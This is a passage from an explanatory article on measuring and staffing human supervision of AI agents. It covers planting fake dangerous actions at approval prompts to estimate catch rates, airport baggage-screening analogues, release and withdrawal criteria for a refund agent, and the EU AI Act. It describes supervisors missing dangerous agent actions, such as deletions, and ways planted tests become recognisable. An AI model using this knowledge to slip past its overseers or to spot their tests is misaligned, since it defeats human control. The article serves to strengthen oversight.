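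These are people's accounts of what they do, and the same survey suggests that their behavior does not always match. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Some interviewees approved requests because they were in a hurry. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A program that did so could permanently allow an action because a hurried supervisor had approved it twenty times without paying attention.

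Some actions may be better left entirely to the person. One interviewee asks why whenever an agent requests permission to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it themselves. This takes longer than clicking "allow", but having to find the file gives them another chance to notice that it is the wrong one.

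## Testing the supervisor and deciding on release

An approval log records which actions the supervisor allowed and refused, but not how many of the allowed actions were dangerous, so a team cannot use it to calculate what share of dangerous actions the supervisor stops. To estimate that share, the team can plant actions that look dangerous but have no real effect and count how many the supervisor stops.

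### From approval logs to planted actions

The log can still provide early warnings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Both patterns suggest fading attention, but neither measures how much danger gets through. Review times are also easy to distort. If a manager rewards long reviews, people can leave a prompt open while they do something else.

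To plant an action at an approval prompt, the program that runs the agent holds back a genuine request and shows a dangerous one instead, as in Anthropic's experiment. It discards the planted command whatever the supervisor answers and immediately tells them whether they caught it. It then shows the genuine request for the supervisor to judge. The team should first check that the program discards planted commands by testing it with one that would create an empty file. If the file appears, the method is not safe to use.

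The same idea works for other kinds of supervision. To test live supervision, the program can add a false step to the displayed trace and time how long the supervisor takes to press stop. To test after-the-fact review, a colleague can add a fault to the agent's code, as long as a program removes it before release if the reviewer misses it.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea back to at least 1964, when Donald Broadbent discussed it in connection with radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

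In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. This typically happens to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If the screener misses a fictional threat, the machine displays a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

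In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores reflect real ability. They analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

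But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones. A team should likewise expect its supervisors to miss a larger share of real dangers than of planted ones.

It is less clear whether planting threats makes people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in known targets and gave feedback. This seems to have worked by making targets feel more common, and the results suggest that planted targets must share features with the real ones to help.

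Other attempts have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and adding common targets to help them find rare ones. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. It is therefore safer to use planted actions to measure supervision, without relying on them to improve attention.

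### How many planted actions a team needs

Suppose a supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted actions, a catch rate of 90%. The true rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate $p_L$ at which a supervisor would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more:

$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{20-k}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L\approx 0.68$$

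The upper end, about 0.99, is the rate at which catching 18 or fewer would be equally unlikely. The supervisor may therefore miss anywhere from one in a hundred dangerous actions to almost one in three.

| Planted actions caught | Catch rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

If 3% of prompts are planted, about the rate at Buser's airport, a team needs about 3,300 prompts, or 67 sessions of 50, to collect 100 results. Planting more often would be quicker, but supervisors would come to expect danger and would probably catch more than they do in ordinary work.

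If the team wants to know how well its supervision arrangement works, it can divide the 100 planted actions among several supervisors. The interval will then be somewhat too narrow, because one careless supervisor may account for most of the misses.

Comparing individuals takes much more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It took an average of 125 fictional threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, and 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person. In the EU, for example, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return. Most software teams won't collect this much data on each supervisor, so they should be slow to punish or reward anyone for their score.

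### Making the tests hard to recognise

Supervisors should know that some actions will be planted, but not which ones. Airports have found it difficult to hide which threats are planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images with fictional threats. They estimated that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario. Screeners may then learn to look for flaws instead of weapons.

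An agent that asks to delete the production database while changing the colour of a button would be just as easy to recognise. A planted action is a better test when it fits the agent's current work. For example, if the agent is removing unused disks, the planted command can name a disk that is still in use.

The team should vary the kind of danger, how obvious it is and when it appears in a session. Some dangers should be clear only from an earlier step, as with the invoice file that contained more than summary totals. The team should also report results for each kind of danger separately, because an overall catch rate of 60% could mean that a supervisor caught all ten planted deletions but only two of ten data leaks.

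People can also memorise the tests. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and the screeners' average score still rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had become familiar with the images. A software team can avoid this problem by showing each person each planted action only once.

The team also needs to count false alarms. Suppose two supervisors each catch 18 of 20 harmful requests, but one refuses 2% of harmless requests and the other refuses 30%. Over 1,000 harmless requests, the second would block the agent 280 more times than the first.

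People sometimes refuse harmless requests for reasons other than danger, and these refusals are not false alarms. Screeners reject many bags because liquids or electronics are badly packed, and developers refuse harmless commands that seem clumsy. Separate buttons for "dangerous" and "not what I want" would let the team tell these refusals from false alarms.

The team can also plant harmless requests. If supervisors call these dangerous more often than they do genuine harmless requests, they have probably learned to recognise planted requests.

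The catch rate and the false alarm rate are best reported separately, because a combined score can mislead. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that the usual combined score, $d'$, was higher when threats were rarer, though screeners had probably not become better at telling threats from harmless objects.

Airports still need covert tests, partly because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it added no threat. A software team can run a similar test by having the agent itself attempt something forbidden in a sealed environment, without warning the supervisor. This also checks whether the alerts and the stop control work.

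### Staffing

A team that can measure its catch rate can test whether a change in staffing improves that rate. The evidence for the usual recommendations is uneven.

Researchers have studied shift length fairly closely. EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. Buser had 71 professional screeners work for an hour in a laboratory, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, but those without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners could work for up to an hour but chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average. Their detection declined over time only when they were checking many images per minute.

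These results seem to conflict with the vigilance experiments, in which people got worse within half an hour. One reason may be that screeners have to make a decision about every bag, whereas someone watching for a rare signal can stop paying attention without noticing. Live watching is more like the vigilance experiments, so it makes sense to keep spells of it to 20 or 30 minutes. Approval prompts are more like baggage screening, so limiting their number and pace is probably more important than limiting the time spent on them.

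Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating supervisors between tasks, though the evidence for this comes mainly from research into other kinds of work. There is better evidence for protected time, which means that a supervisor has no other work to finish during their shift, because complacency appears in experiments when people have several tasks at once.

Incidents such as Grigorev's missing state file are a reason to choose a supervisor who knows the system, but they do not show how much this knowledge helps. A team could find out by testing the project's developers and colleagues from another team on the same planted actions.

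Little experimental evidence is needed to show that the supervisor should have the authority to stop the agent, because a supervisor who has to ask a manager first will often be too late. The supervisor also has to be willing to use that authority, so Mitchell and colleagues advise against choosing someone who benefits from the approval, such as a developer who has promised the feature by Friday.

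The evidence for a second reviewer is mixed. Having two people search together was another of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried without success. Double screening of mammograms looks more promising, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting extra cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

Two reviewers will probably miss many of the same dangerous actions, as people and the automatic check did in Anthropic's experiment. Each may also assume that the other is checking carefully, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers. To reduce this risk, each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's, and either should be able to block the action.

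### Working through a release decision

Suppose a team has tested an agent that decides on customer refunds, and wants to know how many of its faults would be corrected in staging. The team can estimate each link in the chain from fault to correction:

- It recreates 20 faults that earlier refund systems had in production. Twelve show up in staging, or 0.6.
- It gives the supervisor 20 traces that each contain a fault. The supervisor notices and understands ten, or 0.5.
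- It runs ten drills in which the supervisor knows about a fault and has to get it fixed before release. Nine succeed, or 0.9.

This treats noticing and understanding as one step. The share of faults that stay out of production is

$$0.6\times 0.5\times 0.9=0.27$$

So 27% of the faults stay out and 73% reach customers. Improving one link multiplies the result by its new value divided by its old one. Raising supervision from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the result by 1.8, while raising the tests from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.5. Making the last link perfect would multiply it by only 1.1. Supervision is therefore the best place to start, and the tests come next:

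| | Fault shows up | Supervisor notices and understands | Someone fixes it in time | Faults kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| With better supervision | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49% |
| With better tests as well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

There are too few cases to be sure that supervision is weaker than the tests. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 27% to 73% for supervision and from 36% to 81% for the tests. The time each improvement takes also matters. If the team could improve the tests in a week but needed three months to improve supervision, it should start with the tests. Improving them would raise the result to 41%.

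The 73% may also be too high. Better tests will probably reveal subtler faults, which the supervisor is more likely to miss, so the team should measure supervision again after improving the tests. Keeping out 90% of the faults would require each of the three links to reach about 97%. Few teams will manage that, so most also need safeguards that do not depend on the supervisor.

### Criteria for release, wider permissions and withdrawal

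The team should write its criteria before it sees the results, because after weeks of work it is tempting to explain a failure away. For the refund agent, they might be:

| | Release to 5% of claims, up to $50 | Raise the limit to $500 | Withdraw the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's record | No serious failure in 300 unaided staging runs | No serious failure in 1,500 production runs | One serious failure, or a new model that has not been through staging |
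| Planted actions caught | At least 90 of 100 | At least 90 of 100, all involving larger refunds | Fewer than 40 of the last 50 |
| Harmless requests called dangerous | At most 5% | At most 5% | More than 20%, if retraining does not help |
| Stopping | Supervisor stops a test run within a minute | Supervisor repeats the drill with the new permissions | The stop control fails |
| Recovery | Team has reversed a test payment | Team has reversed a $500 test payment | Team can no longer reverse payments |
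| Supervisor | A named person with protected time and authority to refuse release | The same | Nobody is available to supervise |

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 runs without a failure. That rate may be acceptable for small refunds that the team can reverse.

The withdrawal limit for planted actions allows for some bad luck. If the supervisors' true catch rate is still 90%, they have only about a 1% chance of catching fewer than 40 of 50. If it has fallen to 70%, the chance is about 92%, so the team will probably notice the decline. This works only if the team keeps planting actions after release.

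### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.

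Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Many agents meet neither condition. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, but list coding agents under the Act's lighter transparency rules. A customer-service agent can become high-risk if it plays a part in credit or insurance decisions.

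A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, outside the supervised test programmes that regulators run. The provider needs an approved test plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The test can last up to six months, with one possible extension. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A recruitment agent that ranks invented applicants in staging is not being tested in real-world conditions, but one that ranks real applicants for a real job probably is.

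Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the European standard on human oversight was still a working draft, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Results from planted actions would be better evidence that a company complies with Article 14 than a policy that names a supervisor, though they would not prove compliance.

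### Who takes the blame

Naming a supervisor can make it easier to blame the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes shift responsibility for failures from themselves or the system's designers to the overseer. They cite Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Supervisors of agents are especially exposed to this. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company that relies on approval prompts should expect many of its staff to do the same. Nobody could reasonably blame a supervisor for failing to stop a deletion that finished before they had read the command.

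The usual reply is that if a company makes someone responsible for stopping dangerous actions, it has to give them a trace they can understand, enough time, a working stop control and permission to use it. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who lacks any of these should be able to refuse the role, or refuse to approve the release, without penalty.

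Measuring the catch rate also makes it clearer who is responsible. If a manager knows that supervisors catch only half of the planted actions and releases the agent anyway, the manager has accepted the risk from the other half. The release decision should therefore record the measured rate and the name of the person who accepted it.

Supervisors who have the means to supervise are still responsible for using them. The operator in Tempe was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber was also at fault for rarely checking its camera recordings.
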